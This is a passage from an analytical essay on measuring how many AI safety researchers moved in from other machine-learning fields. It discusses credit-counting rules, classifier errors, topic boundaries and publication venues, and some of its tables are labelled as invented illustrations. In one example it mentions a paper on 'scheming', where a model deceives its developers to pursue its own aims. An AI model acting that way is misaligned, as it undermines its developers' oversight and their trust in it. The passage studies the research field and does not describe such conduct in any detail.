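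For people who entered in 2024 with no earlier arXiv paper in any field, Li and colleagues also looked for earlier formal publications in dblp. They resolved 87.1% of these people, and 43.8% of those had such publications. The share for the whole group is therefore between 38.1%, if none of the unresolved people had earlier publications, and 51.0%, if all of them did. A safety study should report the same kind of range rather than rely on arXiv alone, as Movva and colleagues did.

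Li and colleagues linked 96.3% of all entrants to OpenAlex profiles, mostly through shared identifiers or bibliographic evidence. A model that compares publication histories accounted for 3.9 percentage points of that total. On 1,190 authors held back for testing, the procedure ranked possible matches better than two existing tools, and its decisions had high precision and recall. But the test authors had verified profiles, and such authors may be easier to match than most.

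Of the people who entered by 2024, 2.2% had no link, compared with 11.1% of those who entered in 2025, because databases take time to index recent work. This delay would badly affect counts of AI safety researchers, since so many of the field's papers are recent. Li and colleagues also found more than one OpenAlex profile for about one in six of the entrants from 2010–2024, which gives an idea of how often OpenAlex splits one person's work across profiles.

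Finally, they followed people who published in computer science for the first time between 2010 and 2022:

| Co-authors on first paper | People | Published again within three years | Published in third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one with earlier computer science papers | 158,870 | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| First-time authors only | 15,331 | 51.5% | 27.7% |

Experienced co-authors may help beginners stay, or they may choose promising ones. If safety is similar, many of its new researchers won't publish again soon even when they start with an experienced colleague, so a count of everyone who has ever written a safety paper will overstate the size of the field.

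### Dividing credit for one paper

Suppose three students who are new to research write a safety paper with a postdoc and a professor, both converts. A student is first author and the professor is last. Whole counting gives each of the five authors one credit, and fractional counting gives each a fifth of a credit. First-author counting gives the full credit to that student, and last-author counting gives it to the professor.

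Whole counting can produce two different shares. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) distinguishes whether a group participated in a paper from how much it contributed, which depends on how many of the authors belong to the group. If two of a paper's five authors are converts, then converts participated in 100% of that paper but have 40% of its author credits.

The last column of the table adds a second safety paper, by two new researchers.

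| Rule | Converts' share, one paper | Converts' share, both papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting, papers with any convert | 100% | 50% |
| Whole counting, author credits | 40% | 29% |
| Fractional | 40% | 20% |
| First author | 0% | 0% |
| Last author | 100% | 50% |

Counting author credits gives a five-author paper five credits and a two-author paper two, while fractional counting divides one credit among each paper's authors. Both methods give an author the same share of the credit for a single paper, but when a study combines papers, adding up author credits gives large teams more weight.

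First-author counting is best for identifying who did most of the work. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, estimated who wrote what in 730,914 arXiv papers. Many scientists define their own shorthand commands in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and these commands can identify whoever has used them before. In computer science, first authors contributed the most, and contributions fell steeply down the author list. Across all fields, first authors concentrated on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions.

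Yang, Pei and Wu compared their estimates with authors' own statements in four journals and found a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.69. The method measures writing rather than experiments and can miss junior authors who have few earlier papers to trace, so it probably understates students' contributions.

Crediting each paper to its last author is the natural way to identify who chose the topic, since a senior adviser who writes the introduction may well have framed the question. If advisers do choose the topics, persuading one professor to work on safety could redirect a whole group of students. But the author list would look the same if a student had proposed the idea and the professor had only agreed to supervise it.

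The argument for counting every paper with a convert is that converts can make the research possible. If the professor paid for the computing and the postdoc taught the students to run the experiments, the paper wouldn't exist without converts, and 100% is a fair answer. It wouldn't exist without the students either, so new researchers also score 100%. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that people often criticise whole counting because its totals add up to more than the number of papers. The participation figure also overstates how much papers depend on converts, since some convert co-authors could have dropped out without stopping the paper.

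Fractional counting is the best single rule for measuring the converts' share of output, because all the groups' shares add up to 100%. But it gives a coauthor who advised for a week the same credit as one who worked for a year. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) discusses other objections, including that it makes collaboration less attractive and seems unfair to researchers who mostly publish jointly. Those objections matter if the count decides someone's funding or promotion, but not if it only describes a field.

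First-author and last-author shares are still worth reporting next to it. If converts were first authors of 30% of safety papers and last authors of 80%, the field would depend on them mainly for supervision. These shares are accurate only if the author order is correct, and OpenAlex had a bug that corrupted the order until it was fixed in early 2026. They also don't work for papers that list authors alphabetically.

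### Turnover among safety authors

Li and colleagues' method could show how much of the growth in safety papers comes from converts. The study would take all the safety papers from two years, using one definition and one classifier, and divide credit for each paper equally among its authors. It would then sort the authors into the same four groups by when they had published on safety. Entrants would be those who published on safety in the later year and whose first safety paper appeared after the earlier one. The study would add a step to the original method by dividing the entrants according to what they did before.

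With invented numbers for 2023 and 2025, the result might look like this:

| Group | Authors | Safety papers in 2023 | Safety papers in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants: converts | 1,200 | – | 300 | +300 |
| Entrants: safety-trained | 500 | – | 165 | +165 |
| Entrants: new researchers | 800 | – | 140 | +140 |
| Entrants: from outside ML | 50 | – | 10 | +10 |
| Returning | 50 | – | 15 | +15 |
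| Continuing | 120 | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Inactive in 2025 | 280 | 60 | – | −60 |
| Total | – | 100 | 700 | +600 |

Recent converts account for half of the 600 added papers here. To find the share of all 2025 papers written by converts, the study would also have to check which continuing and returning authors had converted earlier. If earlier converts wrote 60 of the 85 papers from those two groups, all converts together wrote 360 of the year's 700 papers, or 51%.

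Records that can't be linked make these figures less certain. Converts are 47% of the 2,550 entrants in the table. If this percentage counts everyone without a linked record as a non-convert, and 11.1% of entrants have no link, the true share could be as high as 58%.

Some of the 280 inactive authors may have gone back to their old subject, which their other ML papers would show. Others may have left research, joined a company that doesn't publish, or just not finished a safety paper that year. Comparing two-year periods instead of single years would count some of this last group as active.

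The turnover method can't replace a cohort like Jurgens's for finding how often ML researchers switch. It is also sensitive to papers the classifier misses. Suppose recall is 80% and someone writes one safety paper in each of the two years. If the misses are independent, the study finds both papers only 64% of the time. It has a 16% chance of counting this person as inactive and another 16% chance of counting them as an entrant or a returning author, even though they never stopped working on safety.

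## What existing data say about who writes safety papers

Nobody seems to have filled in such a table with real numbers. As of December 2026, no known study tracks ML authors who move into safety. The closest studies track other moves. For example, Lu and colleagues tracked computer scientists who moved into AI.

Lu and colleagues also estimated an author's chance of moving into AI in a given year from factors including academic age and prior standing. The chance rose with both at first and then fell, whether they measured standing by publications or citations. If moves into safety follow the same pattern, more converts will come from the middle of the career range than from either end. But the study has only three subfields, including AI, so a systems researcher who begins using neural networks to manage databases could count as having moved into AI, which is a smaller step than starting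 on alignment.

The rest of the evidence consists of counts of safety papers by institution, counts of their authors, and estimates of how many people safety organisations employ. None of it tracks individual researchers as they change topic.

### Papers linked to safety organisations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined which organisations were behind the 2,328 safety papers found by its conference tracker. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked every match to separate real affiliations and acknowledgments from passing mentions. Full text was available for roughly 2,300 papers, and about 600 of these were organisation-linked, meaning that they had a verified tie to something on the list.

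In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) were linked to dedicated safety organisations, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The tracker's makers conclude that these organisations publish more every year, but that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside them.

There were 945 more papers in 2026 than in 2019, and 800 of the additional papers (85%) had no link. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, for example when a paper credits a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that raises the number of linked papers in 2026 from 150 to about 167, or 17% of that year's papers. The share would have stayed at 56% only if the search had missed nearly three-quarters of the linked papers.

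The size of the fall is much less certain, because a single paper changes the 2019 share by 11 percentage points. The makers describe the share as "slightly shrinking", but their own totals are hard to reconcile with that. If about 600 papers were linked overall and 150 of those date from 2026, about 450 date from 2019 to 2025, which is a third of the safety papers from those years. If linked output did rise every year, 2025 had fewer than 150 linked papers out of 744. The share would then have dropped suddenly, from at least about half in 2019–2024 to at most a fifth in 2025, unless the total of 600 includes weaker ties than the yearly counts do.

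The list of organisations matters more than the 10%. A university group that works only on safety counts as outside if the list omits it and its papers credit none of the listed funders. But some of the links are weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about a fifth of the linked total, and a professor can take a grant without joining any of the organisations.

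Google DeepMind appears as an affiliation on 107 papers, but the makers judged that it led only 42 of them. They used a laxer rule for organisations that aren't companies, so some of the 46 papers they attribute to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, count only because a member co-wrote or mentored the work. MATS, the fellowship programme, was credited with the most papers, 48.

The tracker's data also link organisations to papers rather than people, so the same researcher could be counted inside the safety organisations on one paper and outside them on the next. A reader noticed a similar inconsistency in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier list of research on the safety of transformative AI. It included one robustness paper by Hendrycks and colleagues but not another with the same first author and year, although the missing paper had four times as many citations. The reader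 said the main difference was that the included paper had DeepMind co-authors.

Finally, the tracker leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Dedicated organisations probably use these outlets more than university groups do, which would put the organisations' share of all safety research above 16%.

### Outsiders and converts

The tracker's data don't include anyone's earlier publications, so they can't show whether ML researchers who moved into safety wrote the 804 unlinked papers from 2026. The table gives two invented figures for how many first authors are converts, and both fit the tracker's counts exactly.

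| Who the outsiders are | Converts among 150 linked first authors | Converts among 804 unlinked first authors | Converts' share of all 954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly established researchers | 45 (30%) | 563 (70%) | 64% |
| Mostly students | 90 (60%) | 161 (20%) | 26% |

The second row is quite possible, because a popular subject attracts students looking for a first project. Li and colleagues found that growth through newcomers is also normal across computer science, and such growth doesn't show what the newcomers did before.

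Some outsiders may have trained in safety. For example, a MATS fellow who later does a doctorate in an unlisted group may write several safety papers there without mentioning MATS.

Some researchers at safety organisations also moved into safety from other AI work. Stuart Russell had worked on AI for decades before founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which would be on almost any list of safety organisations. Kirchner and colleagues counted 23 articles by Russell in the cluster on aligning agents in their 2022 collection from arXiv and the Alignment Forum. Only Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34) and Anca Dragan (29) had more. They are also Berkeley professors and are known for work on robotics and reinforcement learning.

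By contrast, the most prolific authors on the foundations of alignment, Stuart Armstrong (154 articles), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94), had all worked at dedicated institutes. Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A study of arXiv alone would therefore have counted established ML researchers as a larger part of the field than a study of the forum alone.

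These names are the closest thing in the existing data to a list of converts, but a long ML record and many articles in the collection don't prove that someone moved into safety. Many of Levine's 55 articles may be ordinary reinforcement learning papers that the collection's compilers found useful for alignment, in which case Levine didn't change subject.

Dividing papers by type of institution also doesn't show how many researchers moved into safety. According to the figures in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, safety and reliability made up 14% of academic institutions' papers on generative AI and 20% of companies'. Either kind of institution could employ people who switched from other areas of machine learning, new researchers and people trained in safety.

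The methods used in safety papers also don't show whether the people writing them are experienced ML researchers or newcomers. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, as one would expect from people with ML training, but first-year students in ML groups learn to use the same metrics as professors who have used them for twenty years.

The tracker's makers link every safety paper to its OpenReview page, so finding out who the outsiders are would take fairly little work. Someone could randomly sample 200 unlinked papers from 2026 and look up the first authors' earlier publications. This would estimate the share of converts among these authors to within about 7 percentage points, not counting errors in matching authors to their earlier papers.

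### Researchers who change employer

In 2026, social science PhD students posted a map of the 1,815 people who co-wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The map contains some information about careers within safety. Fewer than 10% of these people had different affiliations on different papers, and most of those who did had moved in mid-career rather than leaving academia as graduate students after their first publications.

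This doesn't show that established researchers are moving into safety, because people can change employer without changing topic. A vision professor who starts supervising work on jailbreaks has moved into safety while keeping the same employer.

The corpus also contains only safety papers, so a mover must have published on safety both before and after changing jobs. Dana Kim, the invented vision researcher, wrote all three narrow-definition safety papers after leaving a university for a company. All three would list the company as Kim's affiliation, so Kim would not be counted as a mover despite being a convert.

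*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It reconstructed the affiliation histories of people who wrote AI papers to study whether companies were drawing researchers out of public institutions. Affiliation histories suit that question, but they would not show whether anyone started working on safety.

The 10% is probably too low even as a measure of job changes. The PhD students also report that over 60% of authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness had several affiliations. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is 454, and 60% of that is 272 people, or 15% of all authors. This is more than the total number reported to have several affiliations.

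Both figures can be right if most authors have a betweenness of zero, so that far fewer than a quarter are above the 75th percentile. At most about 300 people can be above it. Anyone with a single paper in the corpus has a betweenness of zero, because that paper connects all their co-authors to each other directly. So most of the 1,815 authors probably appear on only one of the 200 papers. These people can't show a change of affiliation between papers, even if they have changed jobs.

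The choice of papers drew most of the criticism. The PhD students began with landmark papers and found others through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and searches for prominent researchers. They then compared their selection with four expert reading lists. They wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon.

One reader replied that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that including all the papers listed by fellowship programmes would give a corpus of perhaps 400 to 500. Another noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, just one paper in the corpus, has about 5,000 citations.

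The PhD students defended choosing papers by hand. They had considered fixed criteria but worried that keywords would distort a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. They had also considered citations, but couldn't find a convincing way to compare counts for papers of different ages, and thought citations harder to interpret than co-authorship. They agreed to test a larger corpus. They also accepted that universities might appear more central than they are, because fellowships recruit mentors from universities and fellows may give their graduate programme as their affiliation.

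A reading list of canonical safety papers is a reasonable basis for studying how the field's leading figures are connected, but a bad one for finding researchers who have moved into safety. It will rarely include a vision group's first paper on jailbreaks, and the papers it omits are probably the most likely to come from newcomers.

Larger collections can have a milder form of this problem. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that started with about 350 papers. Its creator collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, then had Anthropic's Claude models read the ones they had confidently classified as safety papers. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, twenty times as many as the hand-picked corpus. But it may miss newcomers who know little of the earlier literature, because they may not cite three of the starting papers.

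The database's creator thinks the vast majority of published papers come from people pursuing academic careers rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe. That would fit the tracker's finding about outsiders, but it is an impression from reading the papers. People can also start an academic career in safety as easily as in any other field.

### Authors with only one paper

Only 22% of authors in Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics corpus had two or more papers in it. Among the 9,634 people whose papers matched only safety keywords, the share was 13% (1,233 people). Some of that difference comes from how the groups are defined, because each additional paper is another chance to match an ethics keyword and move the author into the mixed group.

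Roytburg and Miller left one-time authors out of their network because including them made it too sparse to analyse, and the results would partly have reflected how many one-time authors each field had. This makes sense for studying how safety and ethics researchers work together. But their finding that 83% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields therefore describes fewer than a quarter of the authors, and they acknowledge that it may represent newcomers less well.

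Roytburg and Miller found that 78% of authors had only one safety paper. This could mean that many ML researchers try safety and return to their old subjects, but a fast-growing field could produce a similar share even if nobody left. Suppose the number of authors doubles every year, everyone writes one safety paper a year, and they all stay. At any time, half of the authors arrived within the past year and have only one paper. If everyone instead writes one paper every two years, the share with one paper rises to 75%, close to the observed 78%.

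Comparisons with other fields suggest that one-time authors are common in any narrow corpus. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) studied a conference on the use of data about students' learning. Of the 574 people who first published there in 2023–2025, 105 already had a second paper.

| Study | Papers covered | Authors | With two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics, twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 20,690 | 22% |
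| *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* | One conference, new authors of 2023–2025 only | 574 | 18% |
| *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* | AI in journals, conferences and preprints | 1,165,913 | 25% |
| Lu and colleagues | All computer science, 1990–2025 | 5,299,148 | 70% |

The 25% figure for AI is less reliable than it looks. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* calls its own number of authors implausibly high, and suggests that the small share with more than one paper is a sign of data problems. Splitting one person into several records would cause both, and could also inflate the number of one-time safety authors. Roytburg and Miller took language papers from the ACL Anthology and ML papers from dblp, so someone whose name differs between the two could appear as two people with one paper each.

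The last row of the table is the most useful for understanding one-time safety authors. It shows that 70% of authors have a second paper once the corpus covers all of computer science over 36 years. So many people with a single safety paper must have others on different subjects, though some will have published those only after their safety paper. The 70% can't be applied directly to safety authors, because a student who started in 2025 has had far less time to publish a second paper than someone who started in 1990.

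A count of converts could depend almost entirely on how it treats the 16,126 one-time authors. Suppose half of them had published on other ML topics before. The first-paper test would count those 8,063 people as converts, while a rule that requires two papers in the corpus would count none of them. Neither result is obviously wrong, but a report that "thousands of ML researchers have moved into safety" would be misleading if most of them had written only one safety paper, with a colleague.

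One-time authors also make up a larger share of people than of output. If the papers averaged 4.75 authors, as Li and colleagues found for computer science papers on arXiv in 2023–2025, the corpus would contain about 30,600 author credits. One-time authors are 78% of the people but would hold 53% of these credits. Repeat authors would have about three papers each.

Earlier data also show a few prolific authors and many occasional ones in this field. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 data, most alignment researchers had fewer than five articles, while six had more than 60. Many of those articles were forum posts, which usually had one author or a small team, so the counts aren't directly comparable with counts of conference papers.

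### Authors and full-time staff

Far more people have written safety papers than are employed to work on safety. The 2025 headcount that found 489 non-technical staff also found a better figure to compare with authors of ML papers, which is the number of full-time equivalents at active technical safety organisations, 620. The 200 hand-picked papers alone have about three times that many authors, and Roytburg and Miller's corpus has about fifteen times that many people whose papers matched only safety keywords.

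Much of the gap comes from counting different things. The author counts include everyone who published during a period of six years or more, even people who have since left, while the headcount covers a single year. A full-time equivalent also measures work rather than people, so four people who each spend a quarter of their time on safety count as one. Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly enough to include robustness research, though many people who publish that research wouldn't say they work in AI safety.

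Roytburg and Miller's data include 8,401 one-time authors whose paper matched only safety keywords. If each spent three months of full-time work on that paper, which is only a guess, the total would be 2,100 years of work, equivalent to 350 full-time researchers over six years. That would be a little over half the labour of the entire technical workforce of 2025, even though the one-time authors outnumber that workforce thirteen to one.

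The headcount also leaves out many people who work on safety full-time. Its author used Google's Gemini Deep Research to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that this measures employment at safety organisations and misses academics who don't label their work as safety. The author agreed that the count would leave out someone who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

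The same reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. The technical list has one group in China, at Peking University, whereas ETO, which defines safety research very broadly, ranks China second to the United States. The list also omits most trainees. It gives MATS 20 full-time equivalents, but 63 fellows took part in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme alone.

Other errors make the headcount too high. Apart Research, a safety research organisation, is on the technical list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Some staff at these organisations run offices or programmes and may never write a paper. The reader from academia thought the missing researchers outnumbered the people counted wrongly, which seems right given how many papers come from outside the tracker's list.

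The growth rates are more informative than the totals. The technical workforce roughly doubled, from an estimated 300 in 2022 to 620 in 2025, while the number of safety papers in the tracker rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. To produce that increase alone, staff at dedicated organisations would have had to publish over seven times as much each. This supports the view that most of the growth came from people outside those organisations. However, a list of organisations that misses university groups will understate how fast the full-time workforce has grown.

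The headcount also reports data from Google Scholar, where researchers choose labels for their own profiles. The number of people using the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. These profiles usually list a person's earlier papers, so they could show what people with a safety label used to work on. But people may not add a label at the time their research changes, and some of the 300 had probably been writing about AI policy for years.

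## How classification changes the estimated share of converts

Google Scholar users choose their own research labels, but most counts of safety authors rely on a classifier to label papers. A classifier that is right about nearly every paper can still put many authors in the wrong group, because one wrongly flagged paper is enough to make someone look like a convert.

### From errors about papers to errors about authors

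Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the papers on other subjects, and its mistakes are independent. An author with *n* papers, none of them about safety, then has at least one false safety paper with a probability of

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each paper has a 1% chance of being misclassified and errors are independent, a researcher with 50 papers has a 39.5% chance of at least one error. A 1% rate isn't pessimistic. When Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a second model, the two models disagreed about whether to keep about 2% of papers as safety or ethics, and one model must be wrong in each case.

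| Papers on other subjects | At least one false safety paper | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

When a classifier mislabels a paper as safety research, the paper's last author is probably a professor with a long record on other subjects, who is wrongly counted as a convert. The first author may be a student with no earlier papers, who is wrongly counted as a new researcher. These errors can make it look as if converts supervise most safety research even if they don't.

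Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 real safety authors, half of them converts, and 20,000 established ML researchers who never work on safety and publish ten papers each in the period studied. If the classifier mislabels at least one paper by 1,912 of these researchers as safety, and makes no other mistakes, the estimated share of converts rises from 50% to 83%. Requiring two safety papers leaves only 85 false converts, and the estimate is 54% if all the real safety authors meet the requirement.

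The two-paper rule works this well only when the mistakes are independent. A classifier that mistakes "conservative" reinforcement learning for safety research will probably do so repeatedly for anyone who specialises in it. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from 2% of the researchers, each with half of their papers wrongly flagged. Only about 400 of the 20,000 researchers then become false converts, but the two-paper rule removes about four of them.

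The rule also excludes real converts who have written only one safety paper so far, and these are common in a young field. It would be better to have someone read the abstract of the flagged paper for each author who has only one. In the first version of the example, that means about 1,800 abstracts, which is tedious but feasible.

Classifications from the early years need the most checking, because safety papers were rarest then. In 2019 they made up about 0.3% of the papers in the conference tracker. At that rate, if a classifier found 90% of safety papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 21% of the papers it flagged would be safety papers. At the tracker's 2026 rate of 8.3%, about 89% would be.

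Wrongly classifying an early paper as a safety paper can hide a real convert instead of creating a false one. The cohort design adapted from Jurgens excludes anyone with a safety paper in 2018–2022. A researcher who published ten papers on other subjects in those years has a 9.6% chance of being excluded by mistake. If that researcher moved into safety in 2024, they would not be counted as a convert.

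Missed papers cause a different problem, because a safety paper that the classifier misses is counted as a paper on another subject. Among people who have written three papers, all about safety, a classifier with 80% recall misses the first paper of one in five. Under a rule that requires one earlier paper on another subject, about 19% of these people become false converts. Also requiring two safety papers only lowers this to 14% of the people who still have two identified safety papers. Requiring three earlier papers on other subjects removes the error for this group, because a false convert would need at least four papers.

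When a classifier misses someone's first safety papers, it also makes them seem to enter the field later than they did. If someone keeps writing about safety, the position of the first paper the classifier finds among their safety papers is on average 1/recall. At 80% recall this is 1.25, which is barely a delay, but at 50% it is the second paper, which might come a year or more after the first. Recall may well be lower for older papers, because they were written before some of the field's terms were coined.

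### Moving the boundary of the topic

Even a perfect classifier needs a definition of a safety paper, and small changes to that definition can remove many papers. The tracker's makers sorted their 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. The largest are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). Alignment training means training models to behave as intended. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

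Some people would exclude interpretability because much of it is general science about how models work. Others would exclude adversarial robustness because they consider it computer security. The table shows how these exclusions change the estimated share of converts in the tracker and in Silva and Oduro's ten-conference corpus.

| Papers kept | Tracker | Ten-conference corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
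| Without interpretability | 1,671 (72%) | 1,421 (65%) |
| Without adversarial robustness | 2,030 (87%) | 2,055 (94%) |
| Without either | 1,373 (59%) | 1,294 (59%) |
| Without either or alignment training | 916 (39%) | 896 (41%) |

Removing both topics leaves 59% of the papers in each corpus, but the match is partly luck, because the ten-conference corpus has relatively more interpretability and less than half as much adversarial robustness. Robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of each corpus, so the two teams probably drew the line between them in different places. Anyone who excludes robustness but keeps red-teaming will therefore get different authors depending on whose labels they use.

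Removing interpretability drops both language researchers who were already studying the insides of models when few people called that safety and researchers who came in through safety programmes such as MATS. Whether the converts' share rises or falls depends on which group is larger. Removing adversarial robustness probably drops mostly people with an earlier record in ML security or image recognition, which would lower the share. The early years would change most, because robustness was the tracker's largest subfield from 2020 to 2022.

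Excluding a topic from AI safety doesn't always remove its authors from the count of safety researchers. Suppose someone wrote four papers on adversarial robustness and then one on scheming, in which a model deceives its developers in pursuit of its own aims. This person has worked on safety from the beginning if robustness counts as safety, but is a convert from another area of ML if it doesn't.

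Nobody has measured the net effect of these removals on the converts' share, and the paper counts alone allow a wide range. Suppose converts first-authored half of the tracker's 2,328 papers. Excluding interpretability and adversarial robustness removes 955 papers. Converts' share of the remaining papers would be 15% if they first-authored all 955, and 85% if they first-authored none. Both figures ignore people who would newly count as converts under the new boundary.

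Disagreement about the boundary is also greatest at the conferences where an ML researcher is most likely to publish a first safety paper. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller and found 97% agreement at FAccT, an ethics conference, but only 37% at NeurIPS.

### Researchers whose work gets a new label

A researcher who moves from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots can count as a convert without much change in their research. The same can happen to privacy researchers. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, methods for training models without exposing private data count as ethics, while attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety. Someone who has spent years on protecting data could become a safety author just by testing how easily a language model's training data can be extracted.

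The simplest solution is to report such people separately. A study that linked authors to Silva and Oduro's classes, or to the tracker's, could split converts by whether their earlier work was mainly on reliability, ethics or general ML. Readers could then decide whether moving from work on image classifiers to work on chatbots is a change of field.

Interpretability is harder to classify, because two communities have done similar research under different names. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that language researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at ACL from 2020. The "mechanistic" community began with studies of image models that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published from March 2020, and it turned to language models in 2021. Its members often came from outside language research, or from outside ML altogether, and many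 became interested because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. Language researchers already knew many of the methods this community used on language models, including probes, which are simple models trained to read information out of a larger model's internal states.

Under Silva and Oduro's rule on interpretability, a language researcher who has published on probes since 2018 and started to call the work "mechanistic" in 2024 could count as a safety author from 2018, and so never as a convert. A study that looked for explicit concern about dangerous AI might date the same researcher's first safety paper to 2024, or find none. Labels for single papers also vary. Of 344 explainability papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected, Silva and Oduro put 19% in safety, 45% in reliability, 18% in ethics and 18% in general ML.

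Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to the two communities by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds. This is sensible for a history of the communities, but it would not work for a study of converts. If a paper counts as mechanistic only when its lead authors entered through the mechanistic or alignment community, an established language researcher who takes up the subject can never count as a convert, however much their work changes.

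Technical criteria haven't produced a clear boundary either. One example is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, counted this technique as mechanistic in a popular 2022 guide but didn't count the paper he credited with introducing it.

Sergey Levine's 55 articles in the collection by Kirchner and colleagues make up almost a tenth of the 567 articles in the "agent alignment" cluster, so the decision about how to classify a single author's papers can matter a lot. The cluster's name isn't good evidence that his articles are about alignment, because an algorithm grouped the articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and Kirchner and colleagues named the groups afterwards, partly by looking at who published in them.

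If all 55 articles belong in the field, Levine is one of its most productive authors and may have been for years. A stricter definition that kept only five recent articles would make Levine a convert with a long record in reinforcement learning, and one that kept none would remove Levine from the study. Most individual authors affect the estimate much less. In the cluster on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, the most frequent author had 20 of 593 articles.

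The decision may also affect other people, because Kirchner and colleagues trained their classifier on the arXiv papers in the collection. If these included many ordinary reinforcement learning papers, the classifier probably learned to associate that subject with alignment. It would then have flagged similar papers by researchers with no connection to alignment.

### Authors who publish on both safety and ethics

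The number of papers an author has written can also determine which group they fall into. Roytburg and Miller call a paper mixed if it matches both safety and ethics keywords, and an author mixed if their papers together match both. Of all the authors in their data, 18% are mixed, compared with 51% of those with at least two papers. Each additional paper gives an author another chance to match both sets of keywords, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that experienced researchers tend to work across the two fields.

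Most of this difference follows from the definition. One-time authors are mixed only if their single paper is, which is the case for 9.1% of them. That is almost the same as the 9.5% of papers that are mixed. People with two papers are also mixed if one paper is about safety and the other about ethics. In the corpus, 44.6% of papers match only safety keywords and 45.9% match only ethics keywords. If authors drew their papers from it at random, the chance that someone with *n* papers was mixed would be

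1 − 0.446^*n* − 0.459^*n*

This gives 9.5% for one paper, 59% for two and 81% for three. The observed 51% is below even the two-paper figure, so repeat authors specialise more than chance would predict.

Someone who works only on safety may be misclassified as mixed. The ethics keywords include "transparency", "copyright" and "content moderation", any of which could appear in a paper on the safety of chatbots. As with false converts, the chance of error grows with the number of papers. If each paper has a 5% chance of matching such a word, the researcher has a 40% chance of being classified as mixed after ten papers.

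A study that kept only "pure" safety authors would lose many of the most productive people. One-time authors make up 87% of the pure safety group but 39% of the mixed group. Roytburg and Miller calculated what fraction of each author's keyword matches came from the safety list, so it would be better to set a threshold on that fraction, such as 80%, so that one stray word would rarely change an author's classification.

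Some mixed authors really have moved from ethics to safety. Whether they count as converts depends on how a study classifies ethics. A researcher with four papers on biased hiring software and one on deceptive chatbots is a convert if ethics counts as another ML topic, has always worked on safety if ethics counts as part of safety, and is an entrant from outside ML if ethics counts as a field outside ML.

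### Forum posts and workshop papers

All of these calculations assume that the corpus contains people's safety research. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in online chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing it because they thought it might help companies build more dangerous systems. The collection Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022 contains 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, or about three posts for every paper.

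Counting only main-conference papers probably undercounts researchers trained in safety more than converts, who already have the habit of publishing at conferences. MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post (45%). The count would exclude these posts, as well as a workshop paper that one alum credited with leading directly to a job in alignment.

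A later MATS survey allows a more direct comparison. Its 2025 results for 106 alumni imply that about 68 had published something since the programme, but only about 35 had a paper at a leading conference. Counting only papers at leading conferences would therefore miss roughly half of the alumni who publish. The survey was voluntary and mostly reached engaged and successful alumni, so the true share missed may be higher.

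MATS says its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, while the tracker lists 48 under the programme. This gap also suggests that conferences leave out some of the fellows' work, but it somewhat overstates how much, because the tracker lists some fellows' papers under other organisations.

Recent trainees are the hardest to find in publication records. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of 295 fellows from eight cohorts had at least one publication. In the next cohort, which had about six months to publish, only 12 of 87 did.

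Suppose a field consists of 500 converts and 500 safety-trained researchers. If a conference corpus includes 90% of the converts but only half of the safety-trained researchers, it contains 450 converts and 250 safety-trained researchers, so converts appear to make up 64% of the field instead of 50%.

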